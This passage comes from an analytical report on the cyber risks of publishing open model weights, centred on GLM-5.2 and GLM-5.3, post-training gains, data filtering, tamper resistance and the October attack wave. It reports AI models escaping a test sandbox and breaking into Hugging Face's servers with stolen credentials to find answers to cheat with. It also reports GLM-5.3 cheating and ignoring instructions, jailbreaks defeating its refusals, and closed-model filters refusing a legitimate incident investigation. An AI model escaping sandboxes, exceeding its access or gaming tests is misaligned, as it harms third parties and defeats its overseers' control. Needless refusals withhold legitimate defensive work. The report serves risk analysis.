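| DeepSWE: software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0: long command-line tasks | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| ExploitBench: building attacks from browser flaws | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym: attacks built within two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |

CyberGym understates the change in hacking ability. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains that a model passes a CyberGym task by producing an input that sets off a known bug, without having to find a new bug or turn one into an attack. GLM-5.2 could already do this most of the time, so the score had little room to rise. On the two tests of building attacks, scores rose by factors of 2.2 and 3.6.

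Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, but outsiders have found large gains too. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In August, GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth on the software-engineering benchmark FrontierSWE, KrASIA reported. The claim that the two models share a base comes from Z.ai, but it is consistent with both having about 753 billion parameters.

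Suppose a developer had decided never to publish a model that could solve 100 ExploitGym tasks in two hours. GLM-5.2 solved 29, so it would have seemed very safe to publish. Two months later, Z.ai got a model built on the same base to solve 105. By then, anyone could have downloaded GLM-5.2, which is that base with Z.ai's earlier post-training.

Z.ai did not foresee this either, and wrote in its model card that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company did more post-training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai then held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. It could do nothing about the copies of GLM-5.2 already in circulation.

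This is a serious problem for a generation rule. Once Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3, the rule would have allowed it to release GLM-5.2 as its older model, even if it had kept GLM-5.2 closed until then. But that would have given away the foundation of its new flagship. A developer that wants to follow such a rule should count generations by base model rather than version number.

A person who downloads GLM-5.2 still can't easily turn it into GLM-5.3, because that takes Z.ai's training data, its engineers and a lot of chips. The added danger from the shared base therefore depends on what people outside Z.ai can do with published weights.

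### What other people have added to published models

*Thomson* (2026), the closest comparison in size, describes further training of Alibaba's published Qwen3.5-397B. The model's average score across four groups of tests rose from about 65 percent to 71.9 percent. This gain is useful but much smaller than most of those in Z.ai's table.

Researchers have also improved small models long after their release. In July 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1, along with a version trained to follow instructions using more than 25 million examples. Fourteen months later, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reported that a new method, which trains a model to reason before it answers, used only 7,000 prompts to make the 8-billion-parameter base model a better chatbot than Meta's version. Across 40 training runs on this model and a similar Qwen model, the method beat standard post-training by 3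 to 7 points on chat tests, but only 1 to 3 points on other tests, such as general knowledge.

The work is also getting easier. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how one researcher with a single multi-chip server took a 3-billion-parameter Llama base through all the main stages of modern post-training in a few weeks. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert recalls that his team raised the average score of its OLMoE model from 35 to 48 without changing most of the original training.

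Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such improvements on a common scale by estimating how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. They reviewed techniques that included tools, better prompts and further training. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computing power, and some more than twentyfold. Further training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's results and ran no experiments themselves. The techniques also helped with different tasks, so a developer can't simply multiply the gains together.

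None of these outside projects tried to make a large model better at hacking. OpenAI's researchers tried this with gpt-oss in 2025 and gained very little, while Z.ai gained a great deal a year later with a stronger base model and newer methods. Testing a model with today's methods therefore doesn't show a developer how much next year's methods will add.

### Why the jump does not carry over to GPT-3

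Post-training would likely do much less for GPT-3, which is six years old, than for GLM-5.2, which was probably the best open model when it came out.

Reinforcement learning does little for a model that almost never succeeds at the task. The model attempts a task many times, a grader rewards the successes, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. GLM-5.2 solved 29 of 869 ExploitGym tasks, or about one in thirty, so a model starting at that rate would succeed regularly during training. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts has almost nothing to learn from. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) calls this the base model barrier, and shows that when the grader judges only the final result, a large improvement can in the worst case take exponentially many graded attempts. A trainer could get around the barrier by having the weak model imitate a stronger one,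 but someone with access to a stronger model has little use for GPT-3.

The other reason is that the computing power used to train a base model seems to limit how much post-training can improve it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for thousands of post-trained models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of computing power used to train the base model, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed. On four of six benchmarks, this score hardly changed over time, although post-training methods changed a lot. It kept rising in mathematics, but mostly for base models trained with a great deal of computing power.

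OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as GPT-3, Zhang and colleagues put the ceiling at 54 percent on a set of hard competition mathematics problems and 42 percent on graduate-level science questions. GPT-3's ceiling should be lower. It is probably even lower than their curve suggests, because the curve is based mostly on newer models that learned from better data.

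Estimates by Davidson and colleagues support the same conclusion. Improvements equivalent to multiplying GPT-3's training compute by twenty would make it match a 2020-style model trained with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is only a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-5, and by then OpenAI got far more out of each operation.

GPT-3 can also read only about 1,500 words at a time, while GLM-5.2 can read a million tokens, enough for a whole codebase. Further training could raise GPT-3's limit, but probably not enough to make it useful for hacking.

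Zhang and colleagues also found that post-training improves some abilities much more than others. Base models were already close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge before post-training, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. So if a base model never learned much virology, post-training on general tasks probably won't make it an expert. But a base model that has read a lot of code may have untapped hacking ability. Old models may therefore be more likely to surprise their developers in hacking than in biology, although none of the six benchmarks measured either danger directly.

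### More attempts, better tools and cheaper use

A person can get more out of a model without changing its weights, most simply by letting it try again. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in fifty. More attempts don't help if the model can't do the task at all.

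Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, found that allowing many attempts can reverse which of two models performs better. They compared 14 published base models with their finished, post-trained versions on tasks that require using tools over several steps. They gave the base models a harness, simple software that explains the task and passes the model's commands to the tools. On a simulated shopping site, the finished version of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 was more reliable on a single attempt. But with 128 attempts per task, the base model solved over 85 percent of the tasks at least once, and the finished version only 56 percent. Post-training had made the model more consistent, which increased both the number of tasks it solved on every attempt and the number it never solved.

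Oh and colleagues switched off the finished models' step-by-step reasoning, which probably made them look weaker than they are in normal use. Even so, a developer that publishes a base model and tests only the finished version, once per task, could miss much of what the weights can do.

Repeated attempts help only if somebody can tell which one worked. This is easy in hacking, because the attacker can see whether an attack got into the machine. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues gave an imagined attacker eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to improve a hacking agent without outside help. The agent's score on a set of competition exercises rose by more than 40 percent. The eight hours would cost about $35 at the chip prices Lambert assumed for running Mythos.

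An older model can also do better when it has more information about its target. According to noze, the same agent running GPT-4.1 solved 3.5 percent of CyberGym's tasks when it got the least information about the bug and 17.1 percent when it got the most. An attacker who has studied a company's network may therefore get much more from an old model than a general test suggests.

Giving a model more time or computation can improve its results a lot, but in the best direct comparisons training mattered more. When Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 six hours on ExploitGym instead of two, the model solved 39 tasks instead of 29, while GLM-5.3 solved 105 in two hours. In the *Thomson* tests, using four times as much computation on every question raised the original Qwen model's score by 6.1 points to 71.2 percent, slightly below the retrained model's score without the extra computation.

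Falling costs make all of this available to more people. GLM-5.2 would normally need a cluster of chips, but noze points to free software that runs it on a machine with about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the model from disk as needed. The model runs slowly that way, so an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts would wait a long time, but cheaper chips and better software will shorten the wait. If each attempt at a task has a 1 percent chance of success, a tenfold drop in the price of an attempt lets an attacker who could afford ten attempts make a hundred, which raises the chance of solving the task from about 10 percent to 63 percent.

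But newer models also get cheaper. GLM-5.3 Flash has less than half as many parameters as GLM-5.2, and the hosting company Vultr describes it as better and much cheaper to run. Falling costs raise the absolute risk from an old model, but they add little marginal risk where a newer open model is both better and cheaper.

### Filtering the training data

People who run a published model themselves can get around its safeguards (NIST, 2026), so some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

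O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from the full data. For the others, the researchers filtered out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program searched every document for words on a list, and over 90 percent of the documents passed. In the stricter version, the researchers dropped the rest. In a milder version, used for the last stage of training, a small language model checked the flagged documents and kept the ones it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used in training.

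The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but on one of the two tests of dangerous biology they did no better than guessing. The researchers then acted as attackers and trained the models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. Further training on harmless text quickly undid the post-training protection but not the protection from filtering.

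A filtered model still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a passage containing the answer. A second defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text, prevented this. But when the researchers combined further training with supplied passages, they overcame every defence, including filtering and circuit breaking together. This is less worrying because a person who already has the right passage can often read it without a model's help.

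The results on resistance are impressive, but the attack was small. It used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training and took about 17 hours on two chips, which probably cost under $200. A state or a rich criminal group could do far more. The models were also small, and the tests measured knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack.

Filtering may not work as well for other dangers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering lasts best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or for habits such as toxic language. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, which overlaps so much with defending and writing software. One discouraging sign is that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos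 5 even though the company had removed hacking data.

Old models pose a more basic difficulty because a developer has to filter the data before training. OpenAI can't do this for GPT-3 without training a new model, which would defeat the purpose of publishing the original. A company that hopes to publish today's flagship in two years would have to decide now what the model should never learn, but its paying customers might want a model that knows virology.

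### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can apply tamper-resistant training to a finished model, so this method would suit old models better. The aim is to adjust the weights so that later attempts to add or restore a dangerous ability fail or take much longer.

Methods for making a model resist hostile training are weak so far. Casper and colleagues found that even the best withstood only several hundred steps of training when other researchers attacked them, although their inventors often report that a model withstands thousands of examples. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues write that developers can only hope to make tampering expensive, and they doubt that it is expensive enough, since even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

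The defences are also hard to compare because researchers have tested them against different attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) applies the same nine attacks to 21 open models to address this. A shared benchmark should at least stop developers from choosing an attack that their defence happens to survive.

A developer might hope to prove that a model is safe by showing that it contains no information about a dangerous subject. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains why this isn't enough. It defines resistance as the number of training steps an attacker needs before the model's average error on the attacker's data falls to some chosen level ε:

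τ = the smallest *t* for which the expected error after *t* steps ≤ ε

This number depends on both what the model knows at the start and how fast it learns. A good chemist who has never heard of a compound may understand it after reading one article, while a child would need years. A capable general model that knows nothing about a virus may learn more like the chemist. The usual mathematical measure of what a model retains from its data also describes the whole training process, whereas a developer publishes one particular set of weights.

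### What to test before publishing an old model

The developer should first check whether it has a newer model built on the same base. If it does, the newer model's scores are a better guide to what people could get out of the old weights than the old model's own scores. In that case, the developer should publish the old model only if it would also accept the risk of publishing the new one.

If the old model has its own base model, the developer should retrain it with current methods, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and try hard to make it good at hacking and biology. Few developers do this, and Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported such tests before release. The developer should test both the raw base and the finished model, with modern tools and hundreds of attempts per task. It should also give the retrained model reference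 material on the dangerous subject, since that combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*.

The developer should state in advance how skilled, rich and patient an attacker it assumes, as Zhang proposed in the Tsinghua project. Patience matters most for old models. An attacker who downloads the weights today can wait two years for better methods, so the model needs to stay well below the developer's limit after retraining. Nobody knows how large this margin should be, but in the ExploitGym example, starting at less than a third of the limit was not enough for GLM-5.2.

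*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared eighteen training runs on two base models and found that independent runs on the same base tended to fix the same problems. A few cheap trial runs may therefore show where a base model has room to improve, though they can't predict what a new kind of training would do. Because training methods keep improving, a developer that tested a model at launch should test it again just before publishing the weights.

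OpenAI could skip most of this work for GPT-3, because far better open models already exist. A company publishing last year's flagship can't assume the same, because attackers may have no better open model to start from.

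## What happened when GLM-5.3 was released openly

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026. Attackers had no better open model at the time, and GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software almost as well as Claude Mythos Preview. People had argued since April about what would happen if criminals got such a model. The release tested their predictions, but the results so far are hard to interpret.

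### Two weeks between the announcement and the weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, which later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

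The hacking ability was partly deliberate. Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise. The company presented this as good news for defenders, who it said needed "an open shield". It claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects' code. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools, so that a few closed developers would not control those tools.

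The two-week delay was probably too short to protect many people. If a partner had found and reported a flaw on the first day, the maintainers would have had 14 days to fix it before everyone had the model. Finders usually allow 90 days before publishing a flaw. The delay also gave Z.ai time to improve the three safeguards it had described, which were screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or altered the model after publication.

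*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at attacking software. Z.ai dropped its restrictions after two weeks and later published a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence.

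### How good GLM-5.3 is at hacking

On 17 September the US government's testing centre, CAISI, published its assessment that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic published a report on 29 September that compared the model directly with Mythos Preview.

The main comparison used ExploitBench, the test of building attacks from known browser flaws. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), according to *GLM-5.3*, a post on the hosting company Donweb's blog. Two equally good models would often differ by six successes by chance, so this result doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better.

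Z.ai's own figure of 54.4 percent on ExploitBench looks much higher because it measures progress through an attack, so a model can earn many points without finishing one. A browser attack has several stages, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, counts the tasks in which a model reaches each stage. A skilled person could use an unfinished attack, but a novice probably could not.

Mythos Preview is a demanding standard. Epoch AI examined whether people had exaggerated its abilities and concluded that it was a big advance in exploiting flaws, well ahead of OpenAI's later GPT-5.5. Older tests did not show the difference because both models scored close to the maximum.

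GLM-5.3 did less well at carrying out whole operations. The security research firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed only three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but someone who wants to rob a company with GLM-5.3 will still usually need to do part of the work.

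*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in separate evaluations the model also violated instructions and got some answers by cheating. This is a problem for defenders too, since a security team that tells the model to examine one server needs to know that it will leave the others alone.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to warn people about it, since anyone who believes that open models are dangerous has a reason to pay for a closed one. A Chinese model as good as Mythos Preview would also support Anthropic's prediction in April that others would soon catch up. Z.ai wanted people to use GLM-5.3, so it too had a reason to make the model sound powerful. Because both companies gain from the claim that GLM-5.3 is powerful, their agreement is weak evidence for it.

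Better evidence comes from testers who sell no competing model. CAISI and Irregular both ranked GLM-5.3 first among the open models they had tested, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found a big improvement over GLM-5.2. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to stay ahead of China's, but that gives it no obvious reason to praise a Chinese model. These results support Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable, though not the exact comparison with Mythos Preview. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and rerun the tests on it, but only people to whom Anthropic gives access to Mythos Preview can repeat the whole comparison.

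### How easily attackers can get past its safeguards

Anthropic's more serious criticism was that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". In simulated tests for their report, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's refusals between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques never worked on the Claude models with their safeguards on.

Even the lowest of these rates offers little protection, because an attacker who makes three independent attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

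The comparison with Claude fairly describes what an attacker faces, but it is a less fair way to judge how carefully Z.ai trained its model, because Claude has filters on Anthropic's servers as well as refusal training.

In its July assessment, NIST found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick than other Chinese open models, but that helps only against people who don't know how to alter a model. Fasano and colleagues blame Z.ai's "lax safeguards" for increasing what malicious people can do. Blaming the decision to publish would be more accurate, because no developer knows how to make safeguards that people can't remove from a published model.

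### Lambert's reply

On 6 October, a week after Anthropic's report, Nathan Lambert published an essay called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview. But the weights had been public for more than a month, and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

Lambert concluded that people had been wrong about Mythos in April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Anthropic had written that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread. Lambert thought that if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, there would have been more attacks, but the world "would have been more or less fine". He expected existing trends to accelerate, without a sudden jump in risk. He also pointed out that people who fear open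 models were in effect predicting harm on a new scale, and that observers could now check this prediction.

Lambert was right to ask for a prediction that could be proved wrong, but GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of what would have happened in April. Its weights came out more than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and defenders had used that time. Mozilla, for example, had already fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox. An attacker with Mythos in April would have found those flaws open, but by the time GLM-5.3 was available in September, they were closed on machines whose owners had installed the updates. A quiet September is therefore compatible with both Lambert's view that the danger was exaggerated and Anthropic's view that the head start worked.

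### What a month without attributed attacks can show

If GLM-5.3 had shut down a country's power grid or its banks, people would have noticed, even if no one had traced the outage to the model. A month without such an outage is therefore good evidence against the most dramatic fears, at least in the short term.

It is much weaker evidence about ordinary crime and spying, because investigators can rarely identify the model. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine leaves no record on a developer's servers. The victim sees the commands that reached its network but usually can't tell whether GLM-5.3, another model or a person wrote them.

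A simple calculation shows how much the silence rules out. Suppose investigators publicly trace one in twenty serious attacks to a particular model within a month, and each attack has the same independent chance. If criminals used GLM-5.3 for *n* serious attacks, the chance that the public heard of none is:

0.95^*n*

If investigators trace one attack in twenty, the chance of hearing nothing after ten attacks is 60 percent, so the silence would be unsurprising. After a hundred attacks the chance is 0.6 percent, so the silence would be strong evidence that there were fewer. But the result depends on the one-in-twenty figure, which is only an illustration. If investigators trace one attack in 200, there is a 61 percent chance of hearing nothing even after a hundred attacks.

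Attacks using GLM-5.3 would also take time to become public. A criminal who downloaded the model in late August had to set it up, find a usable flaw, choose a victim and break in. The victim then had to notice the break-in, investigate and decide to publish. Spies try to stay hidden for months or years, so their use of the model would be among the last to come to light.

Investigators can sometimes recognise AI in an attack. In August, the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. The attack happened before GLM-5.3's weights were public, but it shows that attackers had begun to use open AI tools against important targets.

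### The attacks and disclosures of October

In a second essay, published on 30 October, Lambert describes a rush of critical vulnerabilities that people had begun to call "Black October". They included PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were overstretched. On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected that hackers had stolen billions of dollars.

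It is unclear how much GLM-5.3 contributed to any of this. By the end of October, nobody appears to have publicly traced a serious attack to the model. Lambert notes that cryptocurrency companies have suffered large thefts for years. Disclosed vulnerabilities could also rise without a rise in attacks, because defenders disclose most flaws so that people can fix them, and they would find more if they were using AI to search more thoroughly. The increase would then be partly good news, although attackers can also use each disclosure to target machines that still lack the update.

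To find out what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's staff used it to create a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened the site in Firefox, even if they didn't click on anything. Lambert points out that a real attacker would still have to bring victims to the site, so finding the flaw is one step of several. But criminals have long experience of luring people to websites, and most of them lacked a reliable way to break into a modern browser.

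Lambert largely kept his view but was less confident in it. He wrote that he should have explained what he meant by "fine", and he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He now expects the software industry to go through an expensive change in how it works, but believes it can manage this.

It may be too late to learn more from GLM-5.3 alone. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November gave attackers who want the best open model for hacking a reason to switch, so future investigators will find it even harder to determine what the release of GLM-5.3 added.

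### How an open model helped Hugging Face

In the best-documented real attack involving a GLM model, the model helped the victim. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. It had reduced their tendency to refuse and put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only one indirect connection to the outside.

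The models broke out and, according to OpenAI, reached the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test solutions. They then used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to get into its servers and look for a way to cheat. The security training company SANS says the intrusion lasted about four days.

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and a combination of these alerts first revealed the break-in, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then had to reconstruct what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

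The investigation began with closed models, used through their ordinary commercial APIs. The Stack reports that the log was full of real attack commands and that the providers' filters blocked the requests. The filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, another DeepLearning.AI article, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

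Hugging Face's security team turned to GLM-5.2, running it on the company's own machines to reconstruct the sequence of events. The log contained stolen credentials, which never left the company's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face fixed the flaw the intruder had used to get in, shut the intruder out and improved its detection. The reconstruction was already under way when OpenAI's staff got in touch.

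The case is good evidence that an open model can help a defender in an emergency. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had a reason to tell the story this way, but OpenAI, which had nothing to gain from it, confirmed that Hugging Face was using them. The case is weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, because Hugging Face needed a model that could read a long log and explain it, which is easier than breaking into a browser. GLM-5.2 could do that job even though it was much worse than GLM-5.3 at building attacks.

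The attack also gives a reason to doubt that closed models are safer. The models that broke in were closed, including one that OpenAI had not released. Withholding their weights kept criminals from using them but did not stop the models from attacking another company during a test.

### Whether vetted access would have been enough

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, concluded from the incident that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused.

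This is a good argument for less restrictive filters, at least on tasks that an open model already does well. Blocking those tasks hinders honest customers but not criminals, who can download the open model. But it doesn't follow that developers should publish the weights of their strongest models, since they could instead let verified defenders use a closed model with fewer restrictions.

Such a model existed at the time. Axios reported that in June, weeks before the intrusion became public, OpenAI had made its GPT-5.5-Cyber model more permissive and more capable. With access already in place, Hugging Face could probably have analysed the log with a stronger model than GLM-5.2. A company that applies for access after a break-in may have to wait for approval while the intruder is still inside, so vetted access works best for organisations that register in advance. Large companies can plan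 for this, but a small hospital or a volunteer software project may not know that the programme exists.

Registration would not have kept the log confidential. To use a closed model, Hugging Face would have had to send the log, including the stolen credentials, to another company. With GPT-5.5-Cyber, that company would have been OpenAI, whose own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI cooperated with the investigation, but a victim should not have to hand its evidence to the company responsible. A provider could offer to install a closed model on the customer's machines, as some do for the Pentagon, but few victims could negotiate that during an attack.

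Vetted access could therefore have worked well for Hugging Face's analysis, but less well for privacy and speed. An older or weaker open model meets much of the remaining need. It can't find flaws that only the strongest models can find, but a defender has months to get approval for that work.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security at Meta, sees large gains for both attackers and defenders. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he discussed why AI has so far favoured defenders, for instance by helping them find and fix bugs in bulk, and how governments could further train open models like GLM and Kimi into "billion-dollar cyber weapons". His newsletter post *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* lists what criminals gain from a private model. They can look for unknown flaws without anyone watching, write malicious software faster,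 and keep up long fraudulent relationships with victims in fluent everyday language.

GLM-5.3 probably changed more for attackers than for well-connected defenders. The companies in Project Glasswing already had Mythos Preview, so a slightly weaker open model gave them little. Before the release, criminals had no model of that level without filters or supervision. Small defenders are in between, because GLM-5.3 gave them an unfiltered model, whereas before they could buy only the filtered Claude Fable 5.

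Those small defenders are also the least able to use what a model finds. An attacker can use a single working flaw the same day, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and install it on every machine, which was also the slow part of Project Glasswing. After the release of GLM-5.3 Flash, a programmer who blogs as jyn wrote that AI can now find and repair flaws faster than people can, and that "the hard remaining part is deploying the fixes". Jyn acknowledged that Anthropic has a financial motive to discourage the use of open models, but agreed with its warning.

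Defenders also have lasting advantages. They can scan a program before releasing it, when no attacker has seen it. Once they fix a flaw and users install the update, attackers can no longer exploit it. If AI helps remove old flaws faster than programmers add new ones, the number of flaws should eventually fall. Lambert expects the number of reported vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time before it levels off. The danger from a model like GLM-5.3 is therefore probably greatest in the first months or years, when attackers can use it to search for flaws too and many flaws have not yet been fixed.

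In June, before GLM-5.3 existed, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep powerful hacking tools in friendly hands. Saxe likewise wants people to stop focusing on denying attackers access.

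That advice suits organisations that can update their software quickly, but it is much less useful to those that depend on old routers, factory controls or medical devices whose makers no longer issue updates. A flaw that GLM-5.3 finds in these machines may never be fixed, and the owner's only real defence is to disconnect or replace them.
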